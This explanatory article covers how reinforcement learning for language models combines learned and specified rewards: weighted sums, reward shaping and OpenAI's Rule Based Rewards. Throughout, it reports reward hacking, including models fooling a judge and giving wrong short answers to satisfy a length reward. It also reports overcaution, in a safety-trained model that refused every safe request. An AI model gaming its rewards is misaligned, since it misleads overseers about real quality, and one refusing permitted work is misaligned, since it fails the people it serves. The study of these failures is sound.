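# Combining learned and specified rewards without creating new optima to exploit

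## Learned rewards, specified rewards and what can go wrong when they are joined

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it in post-training, the phase after a model has learned to predict text, increasingly with several scores at once. One score may come from a second model trained on human judgments of quality, another from a program that checks answers, and another from a formula that penalises length. Training can only maximise one number, so developers combine the scores using a function called the *aggregation rule*. A poorly chosen rule can produce behaviour that none of the scores would have produced alone, or cause training to improve an easy score and neglect the one that mattered.

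A *learned reward* is a scoring function fitted to data, such as human comparisons, ratings or demonstrations. A *specified reward* is one that someone wrote down, such as a rule, formula, unit test or answer check. Each reward in a combination is a *source*. Often one source, the *primary* reward, covers the main task, while others, the *auxiliary* rewards, shape how the system carries it out. The *true reward* is what the designers actually want. Training uses only stand-ins for it, called *proxies*.

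### Policies, rewards and optimisation

A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set it out, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model is therefore itself the policy. For most purposes it is simpler to treat a whole answer as one action, so that the policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reward $R(x,y)$ is a number attached to the answer, and the quality of a policy is its average reward:

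$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)]$$

If a check gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that is right 30% of the time has an expected reward of $J = 0.3$.

Optimisation is the search for a policy with a higher $J$. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the main training methods from this objective. The search is workable because the slope of $J$ with respect to the model's parameters equals the average of the reward times the slope of the answer's log-probability. So the training program samples answers, scores them, and shifts the parameters to make each answer more likely in proportion to its score. It can do this without any information about how the reward computes a score. Because it learns only from answers that the current policy produces, a run can stop well short of the best possible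 policy. A behaviour that is "best under" a reward is therefore one that training pushes towards but may not reach.

### Rewards fitted to human judgments

The usual way to learn a reward is from pairs. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance of each choice to a difference in scores:

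$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(R(s,a_1) - R(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and $a_1$, $a_0$ are the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the person picks $a_1$. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Developers then fit a neural network, the reward model, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(s,a_w) - R(s,a_l)\big)\big]$$

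where $a_w$ is the answer that the person chose and $a_l$ the one they rejected. A pair where the network already has the chosen answer two points ahead adds about 0.13 to the loss. A pair where it has the chosen answer two points behind adds about 2.13, so fitting works mostly on the pairs that the network gets wrong.

The formula that predicts choices between answers uses only the differences between their learned scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no predicted choice, so the learned score, unlike a unit test, has no natural zero. Anyone who combines the two must decide how many points of learned score a passed test is worth, because the data don't determine that number.

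A learned reward can score answers that nobody knows how to write a check for, such as an apology, a poem or a piece of advice, but it is only a guess from limited examples. The human comparisons usually cover answers from an early version of the policy, and training then moves the policy away from that version. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible answers is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the answer's length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token answers. As the policy changes, the reward model has to extrapolate to text unlike anything in its data.

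Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, with a somewhat larger language model as the judge. Although the judge was given the correct answers, training still produced outputs that it wrongly accepted, and real accuracy then collapsed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, because its researchers had found that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training.

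Language model judges can be partly specified and partly learned. A developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model grade against it. The criteria are specified, but the model applying them is learned, so a rubric judge can err in the same ways as any other learned reward.

### Rewards that someone wrote down

A *verifier* is a program that marks an output right or wrong. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, verifiers are attractive because they always give the same output the same score, take almost no compute to run, and let the engineer know exactly what computation the model is being pushed toward. They work only for tasks with a checkable result, which open-ended helpfulness mostly lacks.

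A rule can also be precise about what it measures and still measure the wrong thing. An agent trained on the score of a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items and ignored the race. The problem is less obvious when a reward depends only on the final answer. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) note in *G3PO* that such a reward can give full credit to a correct answer reached through bad reasoning.

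Narrow targets cause problems even when a capable judge scores the answers. In experiments for *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), one variant rewarded a model only for keeping its statements factually supported. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, because the safest way to avoid an unsupported sentence is to write fewer sentences. The obvious remedy is to combine this reward with a second one for covering what the user asked about.

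Even a single verifier often combines more than one reward. Ackermann and colleagues write the typical rule-based reward for mathematics as $R^C + R^F$, where $R^C$ rewards a correct answer and $R^F$ rewards putting it in the required format so that the verifier can find it.

### GRPO and the KL penalty

Many of the experiments on combined rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. For each prompt the current model writes a group of answers, and the method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

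$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.47 and each wrong one about −0.35. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Older methods trained a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory that network would need. Some later versions skip the division by the standard deviation. When rewards come from several sources, the basic form of GRPO uses their combined value as $r_i$, so two answers in a group with the same total get the same advantage, regardless of how much each source contributed.

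The *KL penalty* discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this phase of training. It subtracts from the training objective $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes about 2.3 to the average. The penalty is meant to keep the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, where the reward model is most accurate. It also slows learning, and Ackermann and colleagues cite recent projects that drop it where rewards come from rules. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) similarly reports that different domains benefited from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty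 or none could work better. A run that mixes a learned reward with a verifier therefore has no obviously right setting of $\beta$.

### Several rewards as ordinary practice

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a model whose final training stage merges reasoning, tool use and alignment with human preferences. For reasoning and agent tasks, DeepSeek used a rule-based reward for the outcome, a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, it used a generative reward model, which is a language model that grades each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. DeepSeek combined the three in one stage to avoid the forgetting that can occur when a model trains on one skill after another.

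Amazon researchers made the opposite choice. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an open 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. Training began with imitation of example answers, moved on to mathematics and code, where programs check the result, and ended with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which optimises a preference reward. They ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could game each reward, so that the most gameable one would be optimised for the shortest time. The last stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. But every stage changes the same parameters, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the order does not protect earlier gains. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was 67.8 after the coding-agent stage and 65.6 in the finished model. The loss is small and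 hard to attribute, since two stages ran between the measurements, but it suggests that replacing an aggregation rule with a schedule does not remove the conflict between rewards.

### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

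$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Take $R_1$ as the proxy and $R_2$ as the true reward. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress and is a loss.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no improvement on the proxy can make the owner worse off. If it rewards only the attic, the proxy and the owner's true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two. Leaving things out of a reward is therefore sometimes safe, but it takes some care to see when.

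Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, this holds only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and when two non-constant linear functions differ by more than scale, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of their less restrictive result for finite sets of policies: under a mild condition on the set, every reward has at least one unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it.

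Nearly every realistic proxy is hackable, meaning that optimising it could lead to reward hacking. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Often both rise together for a while before the true reward drops. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, which counts hacking only if the optimised policy ends up with less true reward than a base policy from before training. The looser definition is more useful for comparing aggregation rules, because training under a rule can lose much of the true reward it first gained without leaving the model below its starting point.

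### Three failures and an acceptable compromise

A combined reward is a proxy, so all of this applies to it. Combining rewards also adds distinct ways to get a bad result.

A *new optimum* is behaviour that is best under the combined reward but not under any of the rewards it combines. A developer who trained on each reward separately and liked the results would have no warning of it.

In a *takeover*, a model maximizes the combined reward by satisfying one source and neglecting another that was meant to count. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, asked a small Qwen model for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. A version trained only on correctness worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. A version trained with an additional reward for staying under 200 tokens gave the incorrect answer 1 in 8 tokens. The brevity reward correctly measured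 this answer as short. The model could have satisfied both rewards, since Li and colleagues also obtained a response that was correct and short enough.

An *inherited flaw* is an error in one source that the combination passes on to the trained system. The cause is usually *misspecification*, meaning that a source rests on wrong assumptions and so can give wrong scores with high confidence. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a likely case. Training a model against a rubric reward made its answers much longer, which satisfied more rubric items, but the model failed more often on the items that prohibited invention. Adding a length penalty then made its reasoning much shorter, but accuracy on the target benchmark fell from 24.6% to 20.9%. Adding a source that counters a symptom does not correct the score that caused it.

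An acceptable compromise can resemble any of these. It may well meet the definition of a new optimum, which concerns only rankings under the sources, but it earns at least as much true reward as the behaviour that either source would have produced alone, whereas a harmful new optimum earns less. Unlike in a takeover, every source meant to count still gets a substantial share, at a rate of exchange that the designers would accept. A compromise also gives up some of one real good for more of another, while an inherited flaw trades real quality for points that correspond to nothing.

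Training on each reward source separately helps to tell the failures apart. If a source is flawed, the flaw will tend to appear when the model is trained on that source alone, given enough training. A new optimum created by combining the sources will appear in neither separate run. If the easier source has taken over, the combined run will look like the run on that source alone. Diagnosis is harder with a finished product, as with the flattery that an update brought to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

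### Three outcomes, two sources

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) isolates the new optimum in a tiny problem. The adaptation here uses different numbers and has three possible outcomes. Each row of the table gives an outcome's *feature expectations*, meaning how much of each measured feature a policy that leads there produces on average, and its score from each source.

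| Outcome | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Source 1 depends only on the first feature and source 2 only on the second. Outcome A is best under source 1, B is best under source 2, and C is best under neither. A and B have the third feature in full, although neither source rewards it, and C has none of it.

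A system that answers questions about medicines could be rewarded for a friendly tone and for brevity. A reward model fitted to users' comparisons scores the tone, and a formula scores the brevity. Of three possible answers, A is warm and long, B is curt, and C is fairly warm and fairly short.

Now suppose the third feature is an unnecessary sentence repeating the user's question. Going from A to C gives up 0.4 of friendliness and gains 0.6 of brevity, while going from B to C gives up 0.4 of brevity and gains 0.6 of friendliness. Designers who care equally about the two would see either move as a net gain of 0.2 and C as a sensible compromise.

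Suppose instead that the third feature is a warning about a dangerous interaction with another drug. A was long enough to include it, and B kept it as one of its few points, but C replaced it with pleasantries. If the warning is worth more than 0.2 on the same scale, C is worse than both A and B, and a warning of this kind is worth far more than that.

The two source columns are the same in both stories, so you can't distinguish the compromise from the harm by calculating from those scores alone. The only hint is in the behaviour, since the best outcome under each source includes the third feature. That agreement could be a coincidence or evidence about what the designers want, and this uncertainty is part of why Krasheninnikov and colleagues keep a range of candidate rewards instead of settling on one.

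## Adding the two rewards

The simplest aggregation rule multiplies each source by a weight and adds the results:

$$R(x,y) = w_1 R_1(x,y) + w_2 R_2(x,y)$$

With both weights set to 1, outcomes A and B from the three-outcome example each total 1, while C totals 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Training on the sum therefore pushes towards C, which neither source ranks first. Neither source rewards the third feature, so no weighted sum of them can reward it, even if that feature is the warning about a drug interaction.

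Only the ratio of the weights affects which outcome is best, so it is convenient to make them add up to 1, with a share $b$ for source 1 and $1-b$ for source 2. Mathematicians call this a convex combination. A then scores $b$, B scores $1-b$, and C scores 0.6 whatever the share. C is best when $b$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6 the best outcome is A, which earns nothing from source 2, and below 0.4 it is B, which earns nothing from source 1. A developer who raised $b$ from 0.59 to 0.61 would replace a new optimum with a takeover. (The overall size of the weights does matter if there is a KL penalty, since doubling both has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.)

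Some compromises never get the highest total, whatever the weights. Suppose C scored only 0.45 from each source. Its total would be 0.45 at every value of $b$, while the better of A and B always scores at least 0.5. Designers might still prefer C because they want every answer to be tolerably warm and short.

When two rewards are added with positive weights, no available outcome can score higher on one reward than the outcome with the highest total unless it scores lower on the other. Otherwise, its total would be higher still. So if the outcome with the highest total is harmful, either the rewards leave something out or score it wrongly, or the weights set a bad tradeoff between them.

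### When both sources have the same best policy

The sum is safe for the sources, if not always for the designers, when a single policy is best under both. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove this for rewards that are linear in measured features, but the argument works for any two rewards. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal under both. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every $b$ between 0 and 1,

$$b\,J_1(\pi) + (1-b)\,J_2(\pi) \;\le\; b\,J_1(\pi^*) + (1-b)\,J_2(\pi^*)$$

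because each term on the left is at most as large as the matching term on the right. So $\pi^*$ is optimal under every convex combination. If both shares are positive, another policy can tie with $\pi^*$ only by matching it on both sources, which means that no new optimum can appear.

Many practical combinations come close to meeting this condition. A mathematics problem usually has an answer that is both correct and in the required format, and that answer maximizes the sum of a correctness reward and a format reward at any positive weights. The condition also held for Li and colleagues' remainder problem, so the wrong eight-token answer was not the best one available under any positive weighting. It took over because of the path training followed, which can't be inferred from the location of the optimum.

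If the sources only nearly agree, adding them protects a source less when its weight is small. Suppose some policy falls short of the best possible score by at most $\varepsilon$ under each source. The best policy under the sum then has a total weighted shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$, so its shortfall under source 1 is at most $\varepsilon/b$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and equal shares ($b = 0.5$), that is 0.1. If source 1 has a share of only 0.1, the bound rises to 0.5.

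The guarantee disappears when the two best policies have only some features in common. A and B both have the third feature in full, but the outcome that maximises the summed reward can lack it, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues show with their version of the example. Neither source rewards this feature, and A and B have it only because of which outcomes were available. Adding the rewards keeps the features that the sources reward, but it can lose others that their best outcomes share.

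A shared optimum can also be bad. If a preference model and a length formula both score a short, confident and wrong answer highest, every weighted sum of them will also score it highest.

### What a weight means

A learned reward has no fixed zero point, but this causes no problem when it is added to a specified reward, because adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change which answer scores highest.

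The unit is a harder problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, points measure how predictable people's choices are, not how much those choices matter. Nearly everyone may prefer an answer without spelling mistakes, while people split more evenly over which of two medical explanations is safer. An answer can then lose more points for spelling mistakes than for being unsafe.

The learned reward's unit can also change while the weights and the answers stay the same. Suppose passing a unit test adds 1.5 points. In 73% of comparisons, annotators prefer a well-presented answer that fails the test to a plain one that passes, which gives the failing answer a learned lead of one point. The passing answer has the higher total by half a point. If the developer hires more consistent annotators, who prefer the failing answer 88% of the time, its learned lead grows to two points and it has the higher total.

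Developers can rescale the rewards to a common spread, or pass them through a curve such as the log-sigmoid, before adding them. This removes some accidental differences, but it doesn't determine how much of one good is worth giving up for another. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't determine this either, because it applies to the total reward.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues show how a difference in scale can decide a conflict between two rewards. In their cooking simulation, an agent could turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or avocado toast. One reward gave toast 1 point, and the other gave cake between 0.01 and 0.7 points. The researchers wanted the agent to make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop, because the rewards disagreed about the next step. When the two rewards were added, the agent made toast every time. The larger number may only have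 reflected a different unit, but no one could tell from the sum that the two rewards had disagreed.

In practice, developers often find weights by trial and error. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe how this goes wrong in robotics when a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. They instead asked people to write a separate reward for each environment, and treated each one as evidence about a common true reward. Compared with tuning a single reward for all environments, this took people 51.4% less time on average, and the results lost 69.8% less true reward in environments the designers had not seen. Those rewards were all attempts to describe the same task, so the result doesn't directly cover combining a preference model with a unit test. It does suggest that people are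 better at specifying a reward for one environment than at choosing weights that work in all of them.

### Harsanyi's argument for summing

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 considered how a group should rank options given its members' utilities. Suppose the members and the group all have preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that the group is indifferent whenever every member is, and prefers any option that is better for some members and worse for none. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

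Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that Harsanyi's theorem, which seems to strongly support adding rewards, concerns correctly specified utilities. In Harsanyi's problem, the group is supposed to serve its members' utilities. Two reward sources, however, are often two measurements of what the same designers want, and either may be wrong.

In an example from the same paper, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who can choose a nine-hour flight for \$1, a five-hour flight for \$2, a two-hour flight for \$6 or a one-hour flight for \$9. Alice said she wanted the shortest flight, which the assistant represents as a penalty of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour. Her past bookings were mostly cheap, which it represents as a penalty of 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The first reward favours the one-hour flight, and the second favours the nine-hour flight. Their sum has a penalty of 10 per dollar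 and 10 per hour, which makes the five-hour flight the best choice.

If Alice cares about both money and time, and each source captured one of these concerns, Harsanyi's theorem supports this kind of compromise. But perhaps she used to travel for pleasure and now has a meeting to get to. Her past bookings are then the wrong evidence, and adding them makes her flight four hours longer. The theorem doesn't justify a compromise between a correct reward and a mistaken one.

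Averaging the two rewards can still help when their errors are small and unrelated, just as averaging readings from several thermometers does. It helps much less when one reward has a large error. Optimisation makes this worse because it searches for the answers with the highest totals, and those include answers that one reward greatly overrates.

### A reward inferred from the state of the world

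Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, added a learned reward to a specified one in a setting where the two tend to conflict. They started from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase is still standing in a room that people walk through, they probably wanted to keep it intact.

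Their algorithm considers everything that a person, again called Alice, could have done before the robot arrived. It then looks for the reward that makes the observed state most probable, assuming that she acted on it fairly sensibly. The robot optimises

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

where each $\theta$ is a list of weights on features such as the number of broken vases, and $\lambda$ sets how much the specified reward counts. Shah and colleagues tested the sum in small grid worlds, against the specified reward alone and against two rules for avoiding side effects. One of these penalised any departure from the features of the initial state, and the other penalised making states harder to reach. They tuned $\lambda$ separately for every method that used it.

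| Environment | Specified reward alone | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost reachability | Sum with inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| The same, with a moving toy train to avoid | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Harvest apples, with no task specified | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Keep a train supplied with batteries, full task specified | succeeds | partly succeeds | partly succeeds | succeeds |
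| The same, but only reaching the door specified | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that was never on Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The inferred reward did well because it distinguished wanted changes from unwanted ones. The penalty for any change made the robot break the toy train at once, since a broken train stays in one place. In the battery task, both penalties counted picking up a battery as damage, so they worked only at a low weight, and only if the specified reward already rewarded a running train. The inferred reward favoured delivering the battery, because one battery was already missing and the train was running.

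In the last environment, the vase was far from Alice's shortest path, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When Shah and colleagues assumed instead that Alice could have started anywhere, some of her possible routes would have broken the vase. Its survival was then evidence that she cared about it, and the robot avoided it. They added the two rewards in the same way both times, so the different result came from the assumption about where Alice started, which changed the learned reward.

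Shah and colleagues identify a conflict between the two rewards that tuning doesn't remove. The inferred reward usually favours keeping things as they are, since Alice supposedly arranged them to her liking, while the specified reward usually requires changing something. If the inferred reward has too much weight, the robot may do nothing, or carry on with a task of Alice's, such as harvesting apples, instead of the one she gave it. If it has too little, the robot breaks vases. Shah and colleagues could choose $\lambda$ well in worlds where they had written the true reward themselves, but a developer normally doesn't have the true reward to check against.

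They also tried a Bayesian alternative, which starts by assuming that Alice's reward is probably close to the specified one and then updates on the observed state. The two methods performed about equally well, with slight evidence that addition was more robust. The conflict remained because the starting assumption is predictably wrong. Alice gives the robot an instruction because she wants something to be different from how she left it. In the same comparison, the researchers fixed $\lambda$ at 1 and varied how large they expected Alice's weights to be. Allowing larger weights had much the same effect as lowering $\lambda$, so a statistical assumption made while learning the reward was determining how much each reward counted relative to the other.

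As one remedy, they suggested splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing and the conditions she kept to while doing it, such as not breaking vases. The robot would then add only the conditions to its specified task, but they had no method for making the split. They also suggested that the robot ask Alice when the sources conflict.

### Additions that cannot change the best policy

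Reinforcement learning researchers have long added rewards to help a system find the behaviour that the main reward already favours. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily change which behaviour earns the most reward by accident. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In their first attempt, as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away, and the cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

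In Klassen's small version, a cyclist moves along a line, losing 1 point for each step and gaining 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 point from each round trip and can repeat it forever. Without the bonus, each round trip would lose 2 points.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards each move from $s$ to $s'$ with

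$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If the potential rises by 3 with each position along the line and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), shaping adds 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back. These cancel over a round trip, so its total reward is $-2$, as it was before shaping.

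The general proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works it out for an episode that runs from $s_0$ to a final state $s_N$. If $U$ is the original discounted reward for the episode, the shaped total is

$$U_\Phi = U + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big) = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

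The potential of each intermediate state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so it cancels out. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ remains, but it is fixed before the system acts, so it is the same for every policy. Only the final potential can favour one policy over another, because it depends on where the system's actions lead.

Grześ gives an example with two endings. One earns no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000 and 110, so the agent does better by choosing the ending that earns nothing. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Shaping then changes every policy's score from a given start by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking stays the same.

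Ng and colleagues also proved that unless the designer knows more about the environment, no other form of added reward is certain to leave the best policy unchanged. A good potential can still make learning much faster by showing early whether a step was a mistake. But this kind of shaping can't add a second goal, so designers who want brevity to influence the result need an added reward that changes which policies are best.

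### The same result for a single written answer

For a language model that receives one reward for a whole answer, the rule leaves very little that is safe to add. The episode has a single step. It starts at the prompt $x$, the model's action is the complete answer $y$, and the episode then ends. The final potential has to be zero, so the shaping reward reduces to

$$F(x,y) = \gamma \cdot 0 - \Phi(x) = -\Phi(x)$$

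This depends on the prompt alone and is the same for every answer.

An added term is guaranteed to be harmless for every main reward only if it gives all answers to a prompt the same score. Suppose it gives answer $y_1$ two points more than answer $y_2$ to the same prompt. Take a main reward under which $y_2$ is the best answer, $y_1$ is one point behind, and all the others are far behind. Under the sum, $y_1$ scores one point higher than $y_2$ and becomes the best answer. The same construction works for any difference, however small, if the main reward's gap between the two answers is smaller still.

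Such a term doesn't teach the model anything about which answer to write, and GRPO removes it entirely when it subtracts the group average.

A developer who treats each token as a separate action could also reward progress by attaching potentials to unfinished answers. But with no discounting and a final potential of zero, these rewards still add up to $-\Phi(x)$ for every complete answer. They can affect how quickly the model learns, but they don't change which answer is best.

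Length penalties, format bonuses, style scores and safety rules give different scores to different answers, so for some main reward, adding any one of them would change which answer scores highest. The addition may still be harmless, most clearly when some answer is best under both the main reward and the added term. A developer who adds one is relying on a fact about the task or on a well-chosen weight to keep it harmless.

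### Fitting the weights to a written policy

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made that choice less arbitrary. OpenAI had a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness, with no examples of unsafe requests. It also had a written policy on which requests the chatbot should refuse, which it should answer, and what a good refusal looks like. The researchers wanted to add rules based on the policy without losing what the reward model had learned about quality.

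They first broke the policy into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. These probabilities, together with a few broader classes such as "ideal" and "contains disallowed content", became the features $\phi_i$ in a weighted sum:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

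where $p$ is the prompt, $c$ the answer and $R_{\text{rm}}$ the helpfulness score. There were about 20 features for each type of request.

To choose the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The policy determined the correct order. They then minimised the average, over pairs in which $c_a$ should rank above $c_b$, of

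$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

Suppose the helpfulness model scores instructions for a crime at 3 points and a polite refusal at 1 point. The loss for that pair is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Fitting changes the weights until the refusal scores a full point higher. The loss is then zero, and the pair no longer affects the weights. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the aim was to make the rules strong enough to enforce the safety preferences without changing the final score more than necessary.

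Fitting the weights deals with the problem of units. The weights are measured in the points of one reward model, and fitting sets their size so that the total reward ranks responses in the required order. If the developer switches to a reward model whose scores are spread three times as widely, refitting adjusts the weights to match and takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The developer can also check the ranking on held-out prompts before starting reinforcement learning. On requests that called for a refusal, the helpfulness model alone did not separate ideal refusals from bad refusals or forbidden content, while the sum of the two rewards ranked them correctly.

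Mu and colleagues compared three large models: one trained only for helpfulness, one whose reward model also learned from human safety ratings, and one trained on the sum of the learned and specified rewards. Researchers on the team rated the answers to 353 prompts without seeing which model wrote them.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
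| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is a kind of average that drops sharply if either percentage is low. The model trained on the sum had the highest F1 score, and all three models had similar results on four standard capability tests. But F1 gives the two percentages equal weight, which is also a choice. On a set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found no disallowed content in 96.0% of answers from the model trained on the sum, compared with 99.8% for the one trained with human safety ratings and 69.3% for the helpfulness-only model. A developer who considers one dangerous answer worse than many needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human ratings.

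The first model trained with those ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. Too few of the comparisons for safe requests had included a refusal as the bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. Even after the ratings were fixed, the reward model still led to too many refusals. When Mu and colleagues added their rules to it, needless refusals fell by 16%. An explicit rule can thus offset a flaw in a learned reward if someone has noticed the flaw and can write a rule about it.

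Other experiments support fitting the weights. The researchers also tried setting them by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for one with disallowed content, and multiplying those weights by ten. Hand-set weights generally produced more needless refusals than fitted ones, although some gave greater safety. Dropping the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts also increased needless refusals slightly, so the learned reward was still contributing there.

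How well the rules work depends on the model that applies them. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%. With small graders, the chatbot mostly learned to refuse. The method also requires a policy that can already rank the answers. Mu and colleagues say the method therefore suits refusals better than subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. For those tasks, they suggest using rules for simple requirements and human preferences for the rest.

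OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had used Rule Based Rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including in GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. Developers have since applied written criteria well beyond safety, such as the rubrics DeepSeek used for general tasks in DeepSeek-V3.2. As the range of tasks grows, it becomes harder to list in advance all the kinds of answer that the total reward must rank correctly. OpenAI fitted its total reward to rank four prepared answers to each prompt, but reinforcement learning can find answers unlike any of the four. Similarly, the model in *Learning to Learn from Context* found long answers that scored well on its rubric even though they contained more made-up content.

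## Why training on a sum drifts toward the easier reward

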